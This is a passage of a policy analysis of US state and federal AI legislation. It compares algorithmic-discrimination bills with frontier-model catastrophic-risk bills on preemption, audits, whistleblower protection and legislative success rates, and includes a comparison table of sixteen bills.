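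The dispute over coverage is mostly political. The Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights Advocates on Senate Commerce Committee Markup* (2026) calls for transparency "from companies building and using AI". Companies using AI include hospitals and lenders, which would oppose a frontier bill that covered them. Catastrophic-risk advocates draw the line differently, as the FRONTIER Act shows. Its framework and compliance audit apply to companies with more than $50 million in revenue that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. This would cover a well-funded start-up that the states' $500 million revenue test misses, but not a warehouse company with 400 employees.

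Public and confidential disclosure can coexist because they serve different readers. A rejected applicant needs a report she can see, but a description of how to defeat a model's safeguards against biological weapons should not be published. Colorado's 2024 act kept impact assessments confidential, so fairness-oriented advocates have also accepted some private reporting.

Redaction is more contentious. Security is a good reason to withhold details of a dangerous test but a poor reason to withhold selection rates, which reveal very little about how a hiring tool works. The frontier laws also let companies redact trade secrets, and legislators could copy that exception into a law on bias audits. A vendor might then redact the criterion that caused the disparity. NetChoice, a technology trade group, objects that audits of frontier developers could expose trade secrets and private records, according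 to the Washington Examiner. Both groups of advocates would benefit from a rule that lets an auditor or official see the full document whenever the public cannot.

The Leadership Conference also worries that an intent standard for liability discourages companies from looking for bias. The same reasoning applies to catastrophic risk, because a developer that is liable only for dangers it knows about has a reason not to look for them. Both groups could therefore support liability for harms that a company should have foreseen. But catastrophic-risk advocates gave up claims for damages after SB 1047, and the FRONTIER Act relies on penalties sought by the federal and state attorneys general. The act would preserve generally applicable laws, which presumably include ordinary negligence and discrimination law.

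Incident reports could help both fairness and catastrophic-risk advocates, but currently they do not. Colorado has dropped its requirement to report discovered discrimination, and incident reports about frontier models go to offices that do not focus on hiring discrimination. If one office received both kinds of report, it might notice when the same model was causing problems that seemed separate.

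Whistleblower protection could cover both dangers in one section, but legislators have tended to leave one out. California's special protections are for safety employees who report catastrophic dangers, so an engineer at the hiring vendor would have to rely on other laws. The Great American AI Act, according to DLA Piper (2026), protected employees and contractors who reported any violation of federal law related to developing, deploying or operating AI, presumably including employment discrimination law. Bullock objects that it left out people who report a serious danger that breaks no law, such as a safety researcher worried about a lawful experiment.

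Senator Chuck Grassley's proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover such dangers. But whistleblower groups argue in a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025) that his bill can fulfil its potential only if there are "meaningful AI laws". They therefore oppose preemption. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, has no whistleblower section.

### Do frontier bills crowd out fairness bills?

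Even if the demands are compatible, one group's bills might use up resources that the other group's bills need. This is the distraction argument applied to legislatures. If the argument is right, there should be evidence of it in legislators' schedules, advocates' budgets and governors' decisions.

California's AB 1018, a discrimination bill, did not lose a hearing or vote in 2025 to frontier bills competing for legislators' time. It was ready for a Senate vote when its author held it back. The New York AI Act did run short of time, but mainly because its Assembly companion came late and budget negotiations ran long. Committee calendars and interviews with staff could show whether frontier bills displaced discrimination bills in less visible cases.

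The best evidence that the two causes compete for money would be grant records showing that a funder or an organisation cut its work on discrimination when it took up catastrophic risk. Encode is the closest example, because it began by opposing a court algorithm and later sponsored frontier AI bills. But it still works on present harms. In a press release against the 2025 moratorium, its vice president of public policy, Adam Billen, defended state laws on deepfake pornography and AI-driven fraud. Most donors to AI safety also probably would not otherwise have paid unions or civil rights groups to lobby on hiring software.

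The effect on governors is the hardest to observe, because a governor may feel that one prominent AI law is enough for the year and say so only in private. A veto message that cited a frontier law as sufficient regulation would be evidence of this. But when Newsom vetoed SB 7 shortly after signing SB 53, he cited the state's privacy regulations instead. Hochul signed both the RAISE Act and a law on state agencies' automated decisions around the same time.

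Outcomes within a single session are weaker evidence than they seem that frontier bills crowd out discrimination bills. California's 2025 session fits that claim, since SB 53, a frontier bill, became law while AB 1018, on automated decisions, stalled. But Bauer-Kahan's bills on automated decisions also failed in 2023 and 2026, when no comparable frontier bill was before the legislature. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the frontier bill the legislature had passed, so no frontier law took the place of a discrimination law that year either. Outside California, Youngkin vetoed Virginia's discrimination bill and Polis replaced Colorado's discrimination law, though neither had a frontier bill to sign instead.

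The order of events gives the crowding-out claim a little support. Colorado passed its broad discrimination law in 2024, before any state had a frontier law, and no state has enacted one as broad since. But in the same period, companies organised against such laws and the Trump administration began attacking them. A better test would compare similar discrimination bills under the same governor, in sessions with and without a frontier bill. California comes closest to allowing that comparison, and its discrimination bills failed in both kinds of session. Crowding out may have made some of these defeats more likely, but it probably was not the main cause.

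### A federal bargain at the other group's expense

The strongest conflict would come from a federal law that required disclosure from frontier AI developers and, in exchange, displaced state discrimination laws. Such a law would give catastrophic-risk advocates national rules while taking away most of what fairness advocates have won. The drafts by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would not do this explicitly, since they exempt state laws on how companies use AI, but companies could still persuade courts to read the preemption clauses broadly.

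Bullock points out that the key phrase in the Great American AI Act, "specifically regulating", appears in no existing preemption law, so it is unclear how courts would interpret it. The draft defined development to include evaluating a model before deployment, so the vendor of the ranking tool could have argued that a state could not require it to test the tool for discrimination before selling it. The applicant's right to a letter would have been much safer from such a challenge.

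On 18 June 2026 more than 130 organisations, including SEIU and Common Cause, asked congressional leaders to reject the draft, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). In their letter, also published by Check My Ads, the groups predict that companies would claim that nearly any state AI law, including one on civil rights, regulates development. They warn that a state attorney general with a small budget might then drop a case that the state would eventually have won.

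This objection also applies to the FRONTIER Act, though less strongly. According to Trahan's summary, the July bill would bar new state duties on developers concerning "frontier AI catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party auditing and independent verification, or incident reporting". If "catastrophic-risk" applies to the whole list, as seems likely, states could still require bias audits. If it applies only to transparency, a developer could try to use the clause against an audit requirement like the one in the New York AI Act. Congress could settle the question by adding a few words.

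Fairness organisations have rejected nearly every form of the bargain. In 2025 The Leadership Conference told senators that the moratorium "cannot be saved through edits", and in its July 2026 letter it asked for the "exclusion of any preemption language". Public Citizen complained that the Great American AI Act did not address algorithmic discrimination, including in housing and employment, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the act traded away civil rights and other protections "for nothing in return", the Washington Examiner reported. These groups do not necessarily object to the frontier rules. In their letter, the 130 organisations call some of the draft's proposals important and say Congress should consider them without preemption.

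The catastrophe-oriented side is more divided. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has consistently defended state laws well beyond its main interest. In 2025 it led a joint letter against the moratorium with Encode, Common Sense Media and the Young People's Alliance (published by the Senate Commerce Committee; listed under Common Sense Media). In a paper for ARI, *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, Haykel (2025) examined the threat to laws on consumer protection and on transparency by developers and deployers.

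ARI also endorsed the central demands of fairness-oriented advocates when it signed the Leadership Conference's July 2026 letter to Congress, which called for bias audits, a private right of action, and liability for disparate impact. This is stronger evidence of cooperation than a joint letter against preemption. However, signing a letter requires little and does not show that ARI would spend money or give up part of a frontier bill to win those demands.

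The Alliance for Secure AI opposes the draft's preemption clause but has suggested conditions for accepting one. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). After the FRONTIER Act appeared, an Alliance staff member argued in Fortune (2026) that Congress needs to adopt a federal framework.

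Bullock is the most open to a deal. He calls the Great American AI Act harmful overall because its preemption is too broad, but says "one-to-one preemption", which would replace only the states' frontier laws with stronger federal ones, would be "a very reasonable compromise". He expects an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community would then support the bill or stay neutral. He also argues that the federal government has the expertise and power to write detailed rules that a state agency could not enforce as well. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen doubts the federal government would have this advantage without enough staff, and says understaffing would make the rules "just words on paper".

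A one-to-one exchange would leave discrimination laws in place, so fairness advocates fear other bargains more, but it could still hurt them later. Once catastrophic-risk groups had a federal law, they would have less reason to spend money defending a hiring law against the next preemption bill. Fairness advocates would be wise to ask for explicit protection of state civil rights laws while those groups still need their support.

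Some threats to anti-discrimination laws do not depend on any bargain with catastrophic-risk advocates. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's 2024 act is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast.

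The White House has also tried to win support from other groups. Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*, reports that in return for preemption, the White House offered to pass the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act on digital copies of people's voices and likenesses, and age verification. This would reward child-safety groups and performers, who have been useful allies to the advocates in state legislatures, but it would not meet the main demands of either the fairness or the catastrophic-risk advocates.

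Some state legislators can also object to such trades because they want both kinds of law. In the New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, Senator Kristen Gonzalez defended both Colorado's law on consequential decisions and laws that make AI companies liable for catastrophic damage. Her main bill concerned discrimination, but she saw that the same federal clause would stop both kinds of law.

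### Could one audit profession serve both?

The two groups' strongest common interest is in independent audits, because companies hold most of the evidence that either group wants. The Leadership Conference asks for independent audits to detect disparate impacts in fields such as housing, employment and credit. Steinhauser supports the federal proposal for licensed auditors of frontier developers.

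To audit the warehouse company's ranking tool, a firm would need data on applicants' race and sex, the results of their applications, and people who understand statistics and employment law. If it also audited the large developer's frontier model, it would need access to unreleased systems, secure facilities, and people who can test whether the model helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Few individuals could do both jobs well, but a firm could employ both kinds of specialist or hire them from elsewhere. The FRONTIER Act would let a licensed auditor subcontract specialised work as long as it remained responsible for the whole assessment.

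The two audits could not use the same test for an acceptable result. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor would judge whether a company's precautions are adequate to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A hiring tool could pass such a test and still discriminate unlawfully. For example, it might save employers far more money than it cost rejected Black applicants, but that saving alone would not justify the tool in a disparate impact case. Fairness advocates should therefore resist a general "AI risk" standard that lets benefits to some people compensate for discrimination against others.

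A management standard such as ISO 42001 could apply to both companies, but meeting it would not show whether the hiring tool discriminates or whether the developer's cyber tests are too easy. The standard would need separate technical tests for discrimination and for each catastrophic risk.

The rules for auditors themselves are easier to share. In both fields, a company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. Bullock expects Illinois's law to make auditors compete to cause developers the least trouble. Rules on conflicts of interest, access to records, misleading reports and loss of a licence would address this weakness in both fields. California's new registry and its voluntary system for approving auditors could be a place to develop them.

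A combined profession might also make frontier auditors more independent. The FRONTIER Act's most demanding assessments would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Very few companies would qualify, and an auditor with only three or four possible clients would find it hard to risk losing one. Many more employers and vendors use or sell hiring software, so an auditing firm that also worked for them could survive losing a frontier developer's business. The bill's drafters seem to recognise the problem, since the bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on auditors' independence from the AI industry.

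Advocates can agree that AI needs independent auditors and still disagree about what the auditors should look for. Whoever sets the standards would decide that. Senator Marsha Blackburn's federal draft, for example, would require audits for bias based on political affiliation, according to IAPP's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights*. The statistical methods would resemble those used to test for racial disparities, but many fairness-oriented advocates would have different priorities.

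One inexpensive check could serve both groups soon. An auditor with access to the developer's model could submit pairs of identical CVs, one under a name that employers tend to associate with white applicants and the other under a name they tend to associate with Black applicants, and compare the model's ratings. This might reveal bias before hundreds of vendors built on the model. It would not replace an audit of the finished hiring tool, because the vendor's own training could add or remove bias.

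No frontier law requires such a check, but a developer could promise one in its safety framework. Silva and Oduro found that NVIDIA's framework already covers discrimination at scale. If a large frontier developer made a similar promise, an Illinois auditor might have to check from 2028 whether the developer had kept it. But the developer could argue that the law covers only the parts of its framework about catastrophic risk.

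## Which transparency measures pass?

Most state AI bills fail, whatever they contain. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a Future of Privacy Forum report, reviewed 210 bills that could affect private companies, from 42 states, and counted 20 that were enacted, or about 9%.

That figure is slightly too high because it counts bills as enacted once both chambers had passed them, and nine of the 20 were still awaiting a governor's decision. Newsom later vetoed at least three of those nine: SB 7, on automated decisions about workers; AB 1064, on children's use of chatbots; and SB 11, on digital replicas of people. Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) records the vetoes of AB 1064 and SB 11. At most 17 bills therefore became law, or 8%. However, about 30% of the 210 bills concerned the government's own use of AI, and the count of 20 excludes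 such bills. Among bills that would have put duties directly on companies, the rate was nearer 12%.

Bills on automated and other high-risk decisions made up 11.7% of the total, generative AI 10.9%, employment 9.6% and health care 8.8%. Chatbots accounted for only 3.8% and frontier models for 2.9%, but these two groups did best. Five chatbot bills, including AB 1064, passed both chambers, as did the frontier-model bills in California and New York. No state passed a new stand-alone law on high-risk decisions in 2025, and 19 bills on the subject never got past introduction.

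### Why the counts disagree

Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) counts more than 1,500 AI bills in 45 states in 2026, about seven times as many as Gluck and colleagues counted in 2025. But Gluck and colleagues left out bills that mention AI only in passing, along with those on elections, housing and criminal law, and they note that other trackers had already found over 1,000 bills in 2025. So the gap does not show that activity grew sevenfold in a year. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that the National Conference of State Legislatures, which counts bills on the private sector more generously, found 589 in 2025, up from 86 in 2023.

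Success rates vary just as much:

- State legislators introduced 191 AI bills in 2023 and enacted 14, or 7%, according to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025).
- VCU, a public university in Virginia, found nearly 900 bills from 2019 to 2024, of which 142 passed. That is about 16%, but the total includes study commissions and rules for government, which rarely make enemies.
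- *AI Watermarking* (2026) lists 32 state measures on labelling AI-generated content, six of them enacted (19%).
- Congress enacted 14 of 558 AI bills, or 2.5%, according to *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026).

Counting bills can also give a poor idea of which states have acted. Steptoe lists seven bill numbers for frontier models in Illinois, including two pairs that are House and Senate versions of the same proposal. Six failed and SB 315 became law, so the state's success rate is 14%, even though it has one of the strictest frontier laws in the country. Steptoe lists New York's RAISE Act twice among enacted laws, once as the original and once as the chapter amendment that replaced most of it.

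Lawyers don't always agree on what a law does either. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) names Virginia among three states with a law on independent verification of AI, but Virginia's HB 797 only orders a study of the idea. Epstein Becker Green (2026), a law firm that tracks only enacted laws, sees a 2026 move towards making employers show that their software does not discriminate. One of its main examples is Colorado's SB 26-189, but that law dropped the testing that might have shown this.

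Most of the failed labelling bills in *AI Watermarking* died because the session ended. That is probably true of AI bills generally, which makes their failures harder to explain. A bill that ran out of time may have had powerful opponents, or its sponsor may never have pushed it.

### Sixteen bills compared

The table covers the main fairness, catastrophic-risk and training-data bills in eight states. "Few" companies means a handful of frontier developers, and "many" means at least hundreds. The column on developer support counts only support given before the legislature's final vote, because later endorsements can't explain why a bill passed. "None known" does not mean every developer opposed the bill.

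| Bill | Subject | Companies covered | Main duty | Outside audit | Lawsuits by people affected | Large AI developer in favour | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Frontier models | Few | Reasonable care | Yes | No | Anthropic, with reservations | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Frontier models | Few | Disclosure | No | No | Anthropic | Law |
| New York RAISE Act (2025, as amended) | Frontier models | Few | Disclosure | No | No | None known | Law |
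| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Frontier models | Few | Disclosure | Yes, from 2028 | No | OpenAI, Anthropic | Law |
| Utah HB 286 (2026) | Frontier models, child safety | Few | Disclosure | No | No | None known | Died |
| Connecticut SB 5 (2026) | Frontier models, employment, chatbots | Few or many, depending on the section | Mainly disclosure | None required | Unclear | None known | Law |
| Colorado SB 24-205 (2024) | Automated decisions | Many | Reasonable care | No | No | None known | Law, replaced before it took effect |
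| Virginia HB 2094 (2025) | Automated decisions | Many | Reasonable care | No | No | None known | Vetoed |
| New York S 1169 (June 2026 version) | Automated decisions | Many | Reasonable care | Yes | Mostly removed | None known | Passed the Senate only |
| California AB 1018 (September 2025 version) | Automated decisions | Many | Testing for discrimination | Yes, from 2030 | No | None known | Held over, then died |
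| Colorado SB 26-189 (2026) | Automated decisions | Many | Mainly disclosure | No | No | None known | Law |
| Illinois HB 3773 (2024) | Automated decisions in employment | Many | Ban on discriminatory effects | No | Yes, under an existing act | None known | Law |
| Texas HB 149 (2025) | Several uses of AI | Many | Ban on intentional discrimination | No | No | None known | Law |
| California SB 947 (2026) | Firing and discipline | Many | Ban on relying solely on software | No | No | None known | Law |
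| California AB 2013 (2024) | Training data | Many | Disclosure | No | None in the law itself | None known | Law |
| California AB 412 (June 2026 version) | Training data | Many | Disclosure on request | No | Yes | None known | Died |

Ten of the 16 bills in the table became law, far above the usual rate, because the table omits obscure bills that died in committee. It is useful for comparing prominent bills with one another, but not for estimating an average bill's chance of passing.

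### Few regulated companies

Bills covering few companies became law at the same rate as bills covering many, three of five compared with six of ten, with Connecticut's SB 5 doing both. This suggests that binding only a handful of developers is not the main reason frontier bills pass. The clearest counterexample is California's AB 2013, which became law even though it applies to every developer of a generative AI system, however small. New York also passed a law in 2025 that makes businesses disclose when they use personal data to set individual prices, which could affect shops in every district.

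The number of companies a bill covers seems to matter more for what it can demand. Illinois passed a law requiring yearly outside audits for a few developers. The two bills in the table that would have required audits from many companies, AB 1018 and New York's S 1169, failed. The contrast was similar in Massachusetts, where by late July 2026 both chambers had passed an economic development bill containing a frontier law with annual audits, according to Steptoe, while a bill modelled on Colorado's 2024 act had failed.

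Limiting a bill to one industry does not reliably avoid the problem. Steptoe lists four New York bills that would have made landlords, lenders or property sites test their software for disparate impact, and all four failed. California did pass SB 503, on bias in clinical software, but it regulates the developers, and hospitals that buy the software may even welcome it.

### Disclosure without liability

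This explanation fits the bills better. Six of the eight bills that mainly required disclosure became law. Of the five that imposed a general duty to prevent harm or test for it, only Colorado's became law, and the state replaced it before it took effect.

Gluck and colleagues found the same tendency in 2025. Telling people about AI became the most common safeguard in laws on particular uses, while duties such as impact assessments became rarer. They compare this to "notice and choice" in privacy law, which consumer advocates have long criticised for leaving people to protect themselves.

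But disclosure bills can fail too. AB 412 died, perhaps because it let copyright holders sue, but Utah's HB 286 also died, and it did not let the public sue. Governor Hochul vetoed accuracy warnings that would have cost AI companies almost nothing. Illinois's SB 3444 is the hardest failure to explain. It would have shielded frontier developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. These terms were very favorable to developers, yet the bill failed in the same session in which SB 315 passed with audits and penalties.

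Some laws, such as Illinois's HB 3773 and California's SB 947, also go well beyond disclosure. Each prohibits a particular kind of conduct, so an employer's lawyer can explain fairly quickly what the company must stop doing. A duty to take reasonable care or test regularly is open-ended, so companies have to guess how much work will satisfy the attorney general. Legislators seem to have more trouble passing open-ended duties than liability itself.

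### Support from AI companies

Engine notes that OpenAI had opposed earlier frontier bills before it endorsed Illinois's SB 315. OpenAI's support probably helped the bill pass the House unanimously. Across all the bills in the table, though, those with developer support became law about as often as those without it (two of three, compared with eight of 13). SB 1047 did not become law despite Anthropic's qualified support.

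Bills can also pass despite business opposition. The California Chamber of Commerce led the campaign against SB 947, arguing that its definitions were too broad, but the union-sponsored bill became law. *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento* (Alajaji, 2026) counts the law among the Electronic Frontier Foundation's wins, although the foundation had opposed AB 412, another bill with union backing.

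A developer may also endorse a bill because it expects some frontier law to pass anyway and wants a version it can accept. A company can back one state bill without supporting regulation in general. According to WilmerHale, while Newsom was deciding on the 2026 bills, executives of top AI companies met President Trump and endorsed a plan that favours self-regulation.

### Partisan meaning

Frontier laws have passed only in states run by Democrats, and many Republicans associate laws against disparate impact with diversity policy.

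Political scientists have tested the role of party on larger samples. In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) collected data on which states had adopted AI policies and how individual legislators had voted. They distinguished between consumer-protection bills and economic-development bills. Democrats and liberals were more likely to vote for consumer protection, and states with rising unemployment or inflation made less AI policy. Grossmann, who interviewed Parinandi about the study in *Making AI policy, are we falling behind or rushing in*, summarises it as finding that a legislature's capacity matters as well as party.

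The article appeared in March 2024, before any legislature had passed a frontier bill or a law like Colorado's, so it supports the partisan explanation of consumer protection in general but not of the contrast between the two agendas. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) uses a case study and a survey to examine how an issue that first looked bipartisan became partisan. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States* draws on bills from 43 states in 2023 and 2024, and describes Republicans as preferring minimal regulation and Democrats as favouring early rules with ethical safeguards.

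Floor votes do not always show the stage at which a bill fails. The Illinois and Tennessee Houses both passed frontier bills unanimously, but only the Illinois bill became law. A study of those two votes would find no partisan division and no difference between the bills.

Among the AI bills that Gluck and colleagues reviewed, those introduced by Republicans were roughly twice as likely to become law as those introduced by Democrats. Democrats introduced more than 75% of the bills, but Republicans introduced nearly 41% of those signed into law. Many of these bills limited companies' liability or dealt with government use, so this is not evidence that Republican legislatures would pass an audit requirement.

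Democratic governors and legislatures also blocked or rewrote several of the bills in the table. Party may explain why few Republican states have adopted either agenda, but it cannot explain why Democratic states adopted one more readily than the other.

### The governor's position

Governors' vetoes directly caused two of the six failures in the table, and the threat of a veto probably contributed to AB 1018's delay in 2025. Governors also shaped several of the measures that passed, including the final RAISE Act, Connecticut's SB 5 and Colorado's replacement law.

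Newsom vetoed SB 1047, SB 7 and AB 1064, and a year after each veto he signed a bill on the same subject. Two of the later bills, SB 53 and SB 947, required less than the ones he had vetoed. The third, the chatbot law SB 1119, takes a different approach from AB 1064 but is still very demanding, so weakening a bill is not the only way to win his signature after a veto.

This explanation can easily become circular, because people often learn a governor's position from the veto itself. A fairer test would use only positions that a governor had made public before the final vote. By that test, Colorado's 2024 act counts against the explanation, since Polis signed it despite his administration's known reluctance. Utah's HB 286 failed even though the state's governor objected to the White House's interference. AB 412 and S 1169 never reached a governor, although legislators sometimes drop a bill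 because they expect a veto.

A better test will soon be possible in California. Johnson describes the 2026 session as Newsom's last. After that, supporters of AB 1018 can introduce a similar bill under a different governor, with many of the same legislators still in office.

### Chatbots and children

Laws on companion chatbots, which are built to hold continuing, humanlike conversations, make a useful comparison because legislators of both parties want to protect children. Engine counted close to 100 chatbot bills in 34 states in 2026, at least a dozen of which became law. That is about 12% of the bills, hardly better than AI bills in general. But several bills often compete in one state, and only one needs to pass. Counting states gives a better picture:

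| Kind of law | States with bills | States with a new law |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots (2026) | 34 | About 12 |
| Frontier models (2025–26) | At least 9 | 3, plus a short section in Connecticut |
| Broad duty to prevent or test for algorithmic discrimination (2025–26) | At least 7 | 0 |

The nine frontier states are California, Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, New York, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Utah. The seven with broad discrimination bills are California, Connecticut, Massachusetts, Nebraska, New York, Texas and Virginia. By this measure, frontier bills did about as well as chatbot bills, and discrimination bills did much worse than either.

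The figure of 12 is approximate. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts 12 states that passed companion chatbot laws in 2026. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, also count 12, but they include laws that New York and California passed in 2025. All 12 laws they compare require companies to disclose that the user is talking to AI and to have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide or self-harm. Ten add protections for minors. Connecticut's, for example, forbids offering minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions.

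Several of these laws contain provisions that fairness-oriented advocates have struggled to win. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) points out that Oregon and Washington let individuals sue, whereas earlier broad AI laws mostly relied on attorneys general. Tennessee went much further. According to Engine, the state made it a serious felony to knowingly train AI to provide emotional support or simulate human conversation, and allowed private claims for $150,000 in damages.

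California's SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, comes closest to what both groups of advocates want from their own bills. Companies that run companion chatbots must comprehensively assess the risks to children and submit to independent child safety audits. Tobey and colleagues say that no other US law on these products requires either. According to Steptoe's summary, the auditor's report goes to the attorney general. A child who suffers actual harm can sue, as can a parent on the child's behalf. WilmerHale found no other bill in that session's package with such a right.

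A bill with audits and private lawsuits can therefore pass, but SB 1119 had other advantages. Parents could describe what had happened to their children, whereas a rejected job applicant often cannot tell whether software was responsible. Supporters of the vetoed AB 1064 were also preparing a ballot initiative with stricter rules, which may have made a negotiated law more attractive to companies and the governor.

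The exemptions probably helped as well. Tobey and colleagues found that every state except Hawaii exempts chatbots used for business purposes or other narrow functions, so a bank with a customer service chatbot or a hospital that uses one to book appointments has little reason to lobby against the law. This explanation fits the evidence from AB 1018 better than a count of companies does, because which local institutions a bill regulates seems to matter more than how many.

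Industry support looks more important for chatbots than it does in the main table, but the evidence is mixed. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* described in March near-identical bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. The bills resembled Oregon's law but restricted lawsuits, and all except Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service. Google supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, but by September Arizona was the only one of the six states without a companion chatbot law. The other five states' laws do not necessarily have the text that Transformer examined.

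### Copied bills and changing texts

The strongest pattern among the 16 bills is that those with broad duties usually failed. Only one of the five bills with broad duties became law, compared with nine of the other 11. A standard statistical test would put the probability of a difference this large arising by chance at about 4%. That figure is not very reliable, because the bills were not a random sample and considering five explanations raises the odds of finding a pattern by chance.

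The bills are also not independent of one another. The American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University's Center for Tech Responsibility (ACLU and CNTR 2026) compared 1,804 state and federal bills computationally and report that legislators often borrow and refine one another's language. New York and Illinois took most of their frontier text from California, so the three laws are closer to one success than to three. Virginia's bill copied much of Colorado's approach, so their failures are not fully separate either.

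The comparison also depends heavily on which version of a bill one classifies. The table uses the September 2025 version of AB 1018, but the bill was mainly about disclosure by the time it died. Classifying the final version would move a failure from the group with broad duties to the disclosure group. The RAISE Act, by contrast, counts as a disclosure law only after Hochul's changes. If sponsors usually remove the strict parts of a bill to get it passed, disclosure will look like the cause of the bill's success when it is partly a concession made to pass it.

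A larger study could avoid some of these problems by following every bill through each stage, including those that never had a hearing. Kim's *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty* collects AI bills from all 50 states between 2017 and 2025. Testing the explanations here would require adding to that dataset whom each version of a bill regulated, which local employers opposed it and whether the governor had already threatened a veto.
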